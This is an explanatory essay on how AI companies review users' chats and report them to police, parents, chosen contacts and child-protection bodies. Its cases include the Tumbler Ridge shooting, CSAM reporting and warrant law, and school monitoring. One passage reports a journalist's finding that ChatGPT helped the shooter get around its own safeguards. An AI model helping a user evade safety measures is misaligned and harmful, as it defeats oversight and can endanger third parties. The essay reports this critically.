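Restricted access doesn't stop an authorized reviewer from opening the wrong chat. A log of who opened what can reveal this afterward if someone checks it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps such a log for certain business customers, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress it. Those customers had previously paid for arrangements under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and some can now also get their own audit logs. The page excludes consumer plans, so its promise of a tamper-proof log doesn't cover people using the ordinary Claude app.

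Secure systems protect against a different danger, that someone will copy or steal the material. Anthropic encrypts stored chats and requires multifactor authentication (proof of identity in addition to a password) for remote access. Encryption protects the stored files if a thief takes them, but it can't stop a reviewer who has the readable text on a screen from photographing it with a phone.

OpenAI also holds its reviewers to confidentiality and data protection requirements, which give the company grounds to punish a reviewer who discloses what they read. These requirements work mainly by deterrence, because firing a reviewer who has told a user's neighbors about his drinking doesn't undo the disclosure.

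### Who checks the controls

The outside checks that companies describe mostly cover security or management in general. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. It also hires independent assessors to test its cybersecurity and requires independent security audits of vendors that handle its data. These checks could catch a weak password policy or a careless supplier. Anthropic's list of privacy protections doesn't include an outsider who samples the access records and asks why a reviewer opened a particular chat.

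An outside assessor reviews Meta's entire privacy program. At least once a quarter, Meta briefs a committee of independent board members on the program and the status of that assessment. The assessment goes further than a security certificate because it concerns privacy directly. But the assessor could approve Meta's procedures without examining how people handle flagged AI chats.

When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats during its lawsuit with the New York Times, the company restricted access to what it called a "small, audited" legal and security team. OpenAI didn't say in that description who did the auditing, and the arrangement covered this especially sensitive data, not everyday safety review.

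Business customers have more bargaining power than consumers, who can't choose who reviews their flagged conversations. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that after some business customers objected to Anthropic's storage rules, the company announced a system that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves and decide who reviews flagged activity.

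An outside audit of how reviewers handle consumer chats would carry its own privacy risk, because the auditor might have to read some of the chats. But the auditor could do much of the work without reading any. They could compare the access log with the list of flags to find chats that reviewers opened without a reason, and count how many older conversations reviewers opened for each case. They would need to read chats only to check whether reviewers judged them correctly.

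### When companies publish what banned users typed

Some reviewed conversations end up in threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned for hacking, fraud, propaganda or spying. In a February 2025 report, OpenAI described users who had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for software meant to monitor Western social media for calls to protest over human rights in China. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them.

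Such reports can warn likely victims and help other companies recognize the same methods. They also provide rare public evidence of what safety review catches, though the evidence is selective because the companies choose which cases to publish.

Publishing a report further reduces the privacy of the people it describes. A colleague may recognize who made a distinctive request if the report also gives a date and a country. If the company has misjudged someone, a successful appeal can restore their account but can't withdraw a report that journalists have already quoted. The chats may also contain details about victims, who never agreed to the company's terms.

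Companies can reduce these risks by describing a method without quoting the user. Anthropic did this in the extortion case, which it illustrated with a ransom note simulated by its own staff. Its July 2026 policy allows it to publish research findings, including those from safety research, in aggregated, de-identified or anonymized form. The case for publishing is much stronger for an organized hacking operation than for a man angry at a lawyer, whose messages would teach other companies very little.

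Companies can also privately share what they find. OpenAI's policy permits it to give personal data, including information about how someone used its services, to government authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties if it determines "in our sole discretion" that the person broke its rules. Another AI company could use this information to stop a scammer who had switched chatbots. But it could also ban someone because of OpenAI's mistake, and a successful appeal to OpenAI wouldn't necessarily restore that person's account with the other company.

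## Reports to police and to contacts the user has named

When OpenAI's staff conclude that a ChatGPT user may attack someone, the company can tell the police. If a user seems suicidal, it can instead alert a friend or relative the user chose in advance.

### How OpenAI's police rule changed

OpenAI described its rule for referring users to police in an August 2025 post about users in mental distress. Al-Sibai quotes the condition for a referral in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*: "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others." The company did not refer users who spoke only of harming themselves.

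The criteria OpenAI described in April 2026 are looser. The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, though the risk must still seem imminent and credible. The company's commitment also became firmer, going from "may refer" such cases in 2025 to "we notify law enforcement" in 2026. It still describes police referrals only for danger to other people.

The man who wrote that his wife's lawyer "has it coming" named a target and perhaps a place, but no weapon or date, so in 2025 an investigator could have set his case aside. Under the newer criteria, the investigator has to judge him on whatever else the chats contain, including the drinking and the custody hearing. Looser criteria therefore tend to produce more referrals and also require investigators to read more about each suspect.

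### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Reviewers considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning," as O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister.

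The teenager then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attack, once her name was public. It then gave the account to the police.

On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

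Sixteen days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it found the account today. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that it had not done so.

O'Leary's statement is good evidence that the old threshold was too high for this case. It is weaker evidence that the new threshold is right, because OpenAI made that judgment knowing what the user went on to do. Her letter doesn't give the number of other banned accounts that would also meet the new threshold, and most of their owners may never have hurt anyone.

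OpenAI had started revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so at least some of that work preceded the attack. If staff had applied looser criteria to accounts they had already banned, they might have referred this one in time. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to do a similar review of every message it had flagged in the past year and decide which to refer to the RCMP, Canada's national police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review could find another missed threat, but people would have to reopen many conversations that reviewers had already dismissed.

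Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols by April and was preparing a report, the minister said in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute could therefore examine rules that the public can't see.

### What remains in dispute

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban and the decision not to call the police, but how it reached that decision is less clear. Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated a referral. Some safety staff wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

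British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit, alleging that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this. If it is true, the reviewers recognized the danger and their superiors overruled them. If staff merely disagreed, the threshold they had to apply may be more at fault. Either way, people at OpenAI had already read enough to be worried, so the first decision is poor evidence that the company needed to read more conversations.

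Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, reviewed large parts of the second account's chat history and reported that ChatGPT had helped the user avoid its safeguards. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the account. Without that answer, it is unclear whether better detection might have helped or whether the failure was in how staff handled a flag.

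The province also claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Whether that is true depends on what was in the messages and what the police would have done with a warning received about eight months before the attack.

### The lawsuits and the chat logs

Seven families sued OpenAI in California in April 2026, and 30 more suits followed on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases. In its motion, it argues that most of the witnesses and much of the evidence are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

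On September 21 the province and the local school board filed their own suit in California to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a replacement school. The attorney general at the time said they sued there because OpenAI had made its decision in the United States. She also said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

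British Columbia's privacy commissioner separately asked OpenAI about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. When the company did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce the information in September. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies and whether those replies might influence behavior, not whether OpenAI should have called the police.

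On December 3 the California judge ordered that the chat logs be made public on December 8, except for exchanges about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law restricting disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who had identified herself as a minor are central to the case.

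The ruling suggests that a company's general appeal to privacy may not keep a user's chats sealed. But the user in this case was dead, much of the material had already appeared in the press, and no person or public body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. A living user who objected would have a stronger case.

### The case for a duty to warn

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

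In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they recognize, or by the standards of their profession should recognize, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They may have to warn the victim, call the police or take some other step. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and held that public safety could outweigh the patient's confidentiality.

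British Columbia wants a court to extend this reasoning to OpenAI. The company's reviewers had examined the user's messages, and it considered her dangerous enough to ban. It could probably have helped the police find her, and calling them would have taken little effort. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary on the complaint.

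In Tarasoff, the police received a warning and the killing still happened, which also complicates the province's argument. British Columbia would have to show that a call to the RCMP was likely to achieve more.

### Objections to the duty

A therapist can ask a patient what a remark meant and change the treatment, but OpenAI's reviewers have no clinical relationship with users and may have no way to ask them questions. That weaker relationship doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, because it had specific knowledge of the Tumbler Ridge user. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder to argue that OpenAI could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had already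 reviewed the user's account.

If a company's duty depends on what its reviewers have read, the company could reduce its liability by reading less. Another of the province's claims avoids the comparison with therapists but creates a similar problem. It alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. Sharma notes that to win on that basis, the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's undertaking. A company that made no such undertaking would be safer from this kind of claim.

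Planned attacks are also hard to predict. They are so rare that most of the users whom software flags as planning one are harmless, and reviewers have to pick out the exceptions from text alone. The Tarasoff court required therapists to use the ordinary skill of their profession, not perfect foresight, but reviewers of chatbot conversations have no comparable professional standard. A California statute later limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI, by contrast, has broadened its criteria to include users who name no victim.

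The objection about over-reporting concerns incentives. Suppose a company expects to pay L if it stays silent about a user who then attacks someone, and c if it refers a harmless one. If the user's chance of attacking is q, silence costs it qL on average and a referral costs (1 − q)c. A company that cared only about its own costs would therefore call the police whenever

q > c / (L + c)

With L at $50 million and c at $5,000, the company would refer anyone with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of attacking. At that threshold, 9,999 of every 10,000 people it referred would be harmless. These amounts are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a referral removes the company's liability. It also leaves out the harm to the person the police visit, because the company does not bear that harm. If courts punished only failures to report, c would fall toward zero and the threshold would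 fall with it.

This objection is serious for an open-ended duty but much weaker for a narrow one. A court could require a referral only when reviewers conclude that an attack is likely, and could also hold companies liable for careless referrals. That duty would cover British Columbia's version of events, in which reviewers recommended calling the police, without requiring companies to report every ambiguous remark.

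Legislators could also set the threshold. Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation in February 2026 unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Owen and Hayes urged the government to include chatbots in a revised Online Harms Act. British Columbia's attorney general proposed Criminal Code changes that would make people accountable for what AI systems do. The proposal covers AI actions in general, so it might not settle when a company has to call the police.

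### How many referrals, and how many mistakes

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. If each concerned a different person, it referred only about one in every 4.5 million users. But it made more referrals in those three months than it had received government requests for the content of users' data from January to June, when there were 146, along with 28 emergency requests.

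Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the total has no breakdown. Nobody can therefore tell how many referrals led to a police visit, an arrest or a prevented attack, or how many were mistaken. A rise in the total could mean that OpenAI had found more dangerous users or that it had become quicker to report harmless ones.

A referral can be mistaken even when the reviewer understands every word of the chat. Al-Sibai raises the possibility of "swatting," in which someone poses as another person and makes violent threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. The text of the chat might be convincing, so OpenAI would need to check details such as the account's history and location to detect the trick, which would expose more of an innocent user's data.

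The people Al-Sibai quotes also worry that armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse. Al-Sibai points to a man whom police killed in 2025 during a psychotic episode linked to a chatbot, but doesn't say that an OpenAI referral brought the police there. His death shows that the danger is real, but one case can't establish how often police visits help or harm people in crisis. OpenAI's total doesn't show what happened to the people the company referred.

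Outsiders could judge the rule only if OpenAI followed up with the police and published the outcomes. Without releasing any conversations, the company could publish the number of cases in which police found a credible threat, found none, or used force. Police may decline to share some results, and their failure to find a weapon doesn't prove that the person was harmless.

OpenAI is also adding measures that don't involve the police. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would answer more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats. It also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. These measures are automated, so they don't require anyone to read the chats, and a user who is wrongly flagged loses an answer or a chat rather than getting a visit from the police. But they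 will frustrate some historians and journalists, and a determined attacker can look for the details elsewhere.

### Alerting someone the user has chosen

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adults who may be suicidal. It is now available in most countries on personal accounts, but not on business or education ones. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. Either of them can end the arrangement later.

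If software then detects what may be a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers read the chat next and aim to finish within an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or ChatGPT. The message explains that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes no quotations or transcript.

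The user therefore gets notice of possible human review before anyone reads the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the company won't send the conversation for human review unless the user gets this notice. This promise presumably covers only reviews for this feature, because the company's systems can also flag the same chat for a threat to someone else. Even so, it gives users more warning than ordinary safety review does.

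Consent also makes the alert easier to justify than a call to the police. The user picks someone they expect to respond kindly, and a friend is less likely than an armed officer to frighten them. But the message still reveals something very private. If the user was writing a song about suicide, the friend will wrongly believe they may be suicidal until the two talk. The alert can also go to a partner who has become abusive since the user named them, if the user forgot to remove them.

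Meeting the one-hour aim depends on how many people enroll. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million users enrolled and showed signs of suicidal planning at the 0.15% weekly rate that OpenAI estimated in 2025, software with no errors would find about 13,500 such users a week, or 80 an hour. False positives would lengthen the queue, and it would be longer still if, as is likely, people who enroll are at higher risk than average.

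OpenAI warns that the feature is not an emergency service, and the contact may be asleep or out of reach. The feature also can't help someone who has nobody to name.

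## Children's conversations and images

OpenAI offers users under 18 separate safeguards, including alerts to their parents, instead of Trusted Contact. Protecting children is probably the strongest reason for a company to read private conversations, but it also produces some of the most damaging records a company can hold.

Images of a child's abuse can circulate for decades. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in material that companies sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A child may also tell a chatbot about abuse before telling any adult. But when a company passes on such an image or conversation, it creates another copy for strangers to view. If the company is wrong, that copy can link an innocent parent to an accusation of child abuse.

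### The American duty to report

The federal statute 18 U.S.C. § 2258A requires companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, but does not require them to look for it. Google scans its users' files voluntarily, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

In 2024 Congress extended the duty to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone communicates with a child over the internet to commit a sexual offense. Much of the evidence of enticement is text, so the duty now applies to conversations as well as images.

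Companies must also report doubtful cases. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit interpreted "apparent" to include images that seem to show abuse but may not, so a reviewer who is unsure has a legal reason to report.

Google's detection of known material starts when a trained reviewer looks at a file, decides that it shows apparent CSAM and labels it. Google then adds the file's hash to its database. When a later upload matches, a reviewer sometimes, but not always, opens the new file before Google reports it. Google sends NCMEC the file and a note of whether anyone at the company viewed it. NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is and makes the report available to the police there.

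Hash-matching spares people from looking at the same picture repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, about half of them duplicates. NCMEC's analysts still labeled more than 14.6 million files that year, and they check each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies.

A correct report can still lead police to search innocent people's devices. In the Lowers case, police traced a Google account to a house in Chesapeake, Virginia, where a couple lived with two children. Police seized and searched ten devices there and found no CSAM. The couple's 21-year-old son had moved to another state, where police later found CSAM on his phone and drives.

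### What the report counts measure

OpenAI filed 947 reports with NCMEC in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI says it filed 126,597 reports about 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026.

These figures don't show how many users did something illegal, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or picture and counts later additions to a report separately. It reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads, so some reports may concern images that never existed. Each report may include information about the user and the child, along with the illegal content.

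The national figures for AI are harder still to interpret. NCMEC received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the last figure:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
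| Some link to AI, but too little information to know what kind | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

Amazon's reports account for most of the increase, and they concern material collected to train models, not customers' chats. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that all 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 were matches to known CSAM, and that none involved AI-generated images. The confusion came partly from NCMEC's reporting form. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the form has a box labeled "Generative AI," and that companies mean different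 things by ticking it.

Amazon's reports also gave police nothing to act on. Reports from two chatbot companies, Character Technologies and xAI, often had the same problem. More than half of the reports each company sent in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offense took place, though xAI's reports improved in early 2026. Such reports expose a user's material to more people and do little to help a child.

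In 2025, NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger, about one in 400 of the 21.3 million it received from all sources. The others may also have been accurate and useful, since many concerned older images that were still circulating. Neither NCMEC's totals nor OpenAI's include the number of users whom police investigated and cleared.

### When police need a warrant

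The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's property, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private-search rule, police may look without a warrant at what a private party has already examined. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees had opened a package before federal agents inspected it. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing else of significance inside.

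Courts disagree about how this rule applies when software has matched a file's hash but nobody at the company has opened the file. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed police to open it without a warrant because they considered matching so accurate that the police would learn nothing new. The Eleventh Circuit took the same view in *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026), reasoning that an employee had already looked at an identical file and the computer had only saved someone from having to confirm the match.

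The Ninth Circuit required a warrant in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), as did the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit in *Lowers*. These courts compared an unopened file to a closed container, whose exact contents nobody knows until someone looks. They also reasoned that privacy is a personal right, so a customer keeps his privacy in his own copy of a picture even after an employee has viewed another customer's copy.

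The claim that opening a matched file reveals nothing new depends partly on how reliable the match is. The Fourth Circuit noted that it had no evidence of how often Google's software wrongly matches two different files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes such scanning, cites a small sample from LinkedIn, which reported 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known CSAM. Manual review confirmed CSAM in only 31 of the cases. EFF doesn't explain the other 44. They might reflect loose matching or mistakes in the list of known CSAM, and either would weaken the claim.

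Google's tool for videos also looks for edited or partial copies, so a match may not mean that two files are identical. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match, and it declined to decide whether the rule applies.

Even if matching were perfect, a court that regards privacy in a file as personal to its owner would still require a warrant.

### Why the rule encourages human viewing

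In the Lowers case, Google's software matched 156 files, and a Google reviewer opened 31 of them. Under the private-search rule, a detective could have looked at those 31 without a warrant. She instead opened at least three that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed, and the court ruled that search unlawful. In the states these three circuits cover, a company can therefore make its reports easier for police to use by having employees open more files. This gives companies a reason to expose more of their users' material to reviewers, even though the rule is meant to protect users from the police.

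The incentive is probably modest for known images, because a warrant is not hard to get when the hash matches. In the Johnson case, the judge found that the detective's application established probable cause without describing the videos. Courts have also let prosecutors use the evidence after a questionable search. The Fourth Circuit did so in Lowers, and the Second Circuit upheld the refusal to suppress evidence in Maher, according to Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024). Still, a warrant takes time, and police receive many reports.

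The incentive may be stronger for new images, including those made with AI. A classifier can flag a picture that no employee has ever seen, so the Fifth Circuit's argument about identical copies doesn't apply. Police would then need a warrant to view the picture unless a company employee had already looked at it.

These cases concern stored files, but the same logic could extend to chats. If a reviewer reads only the flagged exchange, police who read the rest of the conversation would learn something the reviewer had not. If the reviewer reads the whole conversation, police might be able to read all of it without a warrant.

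Human review also has a benefit unrelated to warrants. A reviewer can stop a false match before it reaches the police, but only if they recognize the mistake.

### The father whose photographs Google flagged

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and photographed it with his phone. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose the problem. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared it up. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies the father only as Mark.

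Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. Google's classifier for unfamiliar images flagged them, and under the company's usual process a human moderator would then have checked that they met the legal definition of CSAM. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures.

Google's head of child safety later told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. They had also searched the rest of the account and found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video, but he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

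The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history, messages, photos and videos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred." He couldn't tell Mark, because Google had cut off the email address and phone number the police had for him. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December.

He appealed to Google twice, the second time with the police report, but the company refused to restore the account and later told him it was permanently deleting it. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, as well as access to other services that sent security codes to his old number. When the Times asked about the case, Google stood by its decision.

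Something very similar happened to a father in Houston the next day. His son's pediatrician had asked for pictures of the boy's infection, and Google flagged them. The police cleared the father after he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either.

The Times reporter saw Mark's photographs and thought the decision to flag them was understandable. They were explicit, and a reviewer looking only at the pictures would not have seen the exchange with the clinic that showed they were innocent. When Google's reviewers looked further into his account, they found a family video and misjudged that too. Further review helped him only with the police, who looked at far more of his private life and had less reason than Google to err against him.

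Two cases can't show how often this happens. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021, and people it wrongly accuses have good reason to keep quiet. But the cases do show that a human reviewer can uphold a mistaken flag from the software, and that a company may stand by its decision even after police find the person innocent.

A parent today might send the same photograph to a chatbot and ask whether the swelling needs a doctor. The question would give a reviewer some of the context that Google's reviewers lacked. But an abuser could type the same question, so a reviewer couldn't treat it as proof of a medical purpose.

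### Alerts to parents

Parents can link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers' accounts if both sides agree. Linking turns safety alerts on by default but doesn't let parents read any chats. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three reasons for an alert:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Trained reviewers identify behavior that may point to disordered eating.
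- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence.

The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern, sometimes with advice on where to find help. The alert includes no quotations or transcript, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide one. The reviewers therefore see far more of what the teenager wrote than the parent does.

OpenAI added disordered eating as a trigger recently, and it does not appear in *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the same help page. Many teenagers ask about diets and exercise, and ordinary worry can be hard to tell from illness, so this trigger could send reviewers many harmless chats. The earlier version also described reviewers evaluating conversations about violence. The newer one says only that the review process for deactivated accounts "may differ," so it is unclear whether a person always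 reads those chats first.

When OpenAI launched the alerts, it accepted that some would be false alarms, arguing in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was better to warn a parent unnecessarily than to stay silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. That would go further than its usual practice of contacting the police only when other people are in danger.

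The case for alerting a parent is strong when the parent can help, but much weaker when the parent is the source of the distress. If a teenager writes about suicide because their father is violent, OpenAI may alert the father. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. Trusted Contact warns adults before anyone reviews their chat, but OpenAI's description of parental alerts doesn't mention a similar warning for teenagers.

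Linking accounts may also expose chats to another group of readers. One setting lets OpenAI use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models. The earlier help page listed this setting as off by default, but the newer page lists it as on. Parents who link accounts for safety may therefore need to turn this setting off to keep their child's chats out of model-improvement review.

### The privacy price of age checks

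These protections work only if OpenAI knows which users are children. It has been building software that predicts whether a user is under 18. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 settings, which restrict graphic content and romantic or violent role-play. Adults who are given these settings by mistake can verify their age to remove them.

To estimate age, a company has to analyze information about every user, including adults who will never see a restriction. Verifying age requires more, commonly an identity document or a picture of the user's face. Either can connect a legal identity to an account that someone had used under a nickname. If the company or its supplier keeps that information, chats that leak later would be much easier to trace to a particular person.

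Even a low error rate would affect many people. If, for illustration, ChatGPT had 800 million adult users and the software wrongly treated 1% of them as teenagers, 8 million people would have to verify their age or accept a restricted service. OpenAI treats uncertain cases as children, which protects more teenagers but also makes more adults face this choice.

A company could reduce the loss of privacy by having a separate service check the document, confirm only that the user is over 18, and then delete the document. The user would still have to trust that service, and adults without suitable documents might have no way to pass the check.

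### What school monitoring has found

American schools have scanned students' writing for years, and public records laws have let journalists see some of the results. About 1,500 school districts use software from Gaggle to monitor around 6 million students. The software scans what students write and search for on school devices and accounts, at any hour. When it finds possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem may be serious (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*).

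Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. If Gaggle's reviewers screened these alerts in the usual way, the false alarms had already passed human review. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." It also deleted a photography class's pictures because it detected nudity in them, but copies the students had kept showed that there was none.

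The Lawrence figure suggests that human screening can leave many mistakes uncorrected, and it is one of the few measurements that come from the people who received the alerts. It isn't a direct estimate of how often ChatGPT's reviewers would be wrong, since schools see different writing from what people send to a chatbot. The district may also have counted minor but genuine worries as nonissues, and it later adjusted the software to reduce false alerts.

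In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district, were the subject of an alert in a single year. At the district's arts school the share was about one in four, perhaps partly because its students write so much fiction and personal work. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

An alert can lead to a child's arrest. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's joke about killing Mexicans, made after friends teased her about her tan. Police arrested her that morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and didn't let them speak to her until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment." But a state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which left staff little room to consider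 what she had meant.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for psychiatric assessment. Some of those hospitalizations may have saved a child's life, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye says many children remember the experience as traumatic. The county's numbers don't show which outcome was more common.

### When the monitoring records leak

Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the Vancouver district what kind of writing set off Gaggle's alerts. The district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 student documents that included names. Students had written about depression, addiction, eating disorders and suicide, and some of the documents contained role-play with AI chatbots. The screenshots had no password, so anyone with a link could read them.

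At least six students had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school staff before the leak. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. An alert can therefore do harm even when the concern is genuine and the records are not leaked.

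Gaggle has since changed its software so that the links require a login after 72 hours. It leaves them open until then so that school staff can respond quickly from their phones at night. A forgotten password could delay help for a suicidal child, but leaving the links open gives the newest and often most urgent records the weakest protection.

The AI toy maker Bondu had a similar failure when its monitoring console let outsiders read children's private chats. Young children may confide in a talking toy as they would in a friend, and few would understand that an adult could later read what they said.

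### Whether the monitoring keeps children safer

School staff describe cases in which monitoring helped. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A student near Seattle who may have been a trafficking victim used the monitoring to communicate with staff, knowing that someone would read the messages. A counselor in Vancouver said families often learn of problems through the alerts.

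Stories like these can't show how many children would have received help anyway. No independent research shows that the software lowers suicide rates or violence, and a 2023 review by RAND, a research organization, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. One of its authors noted that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counselors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counselor.

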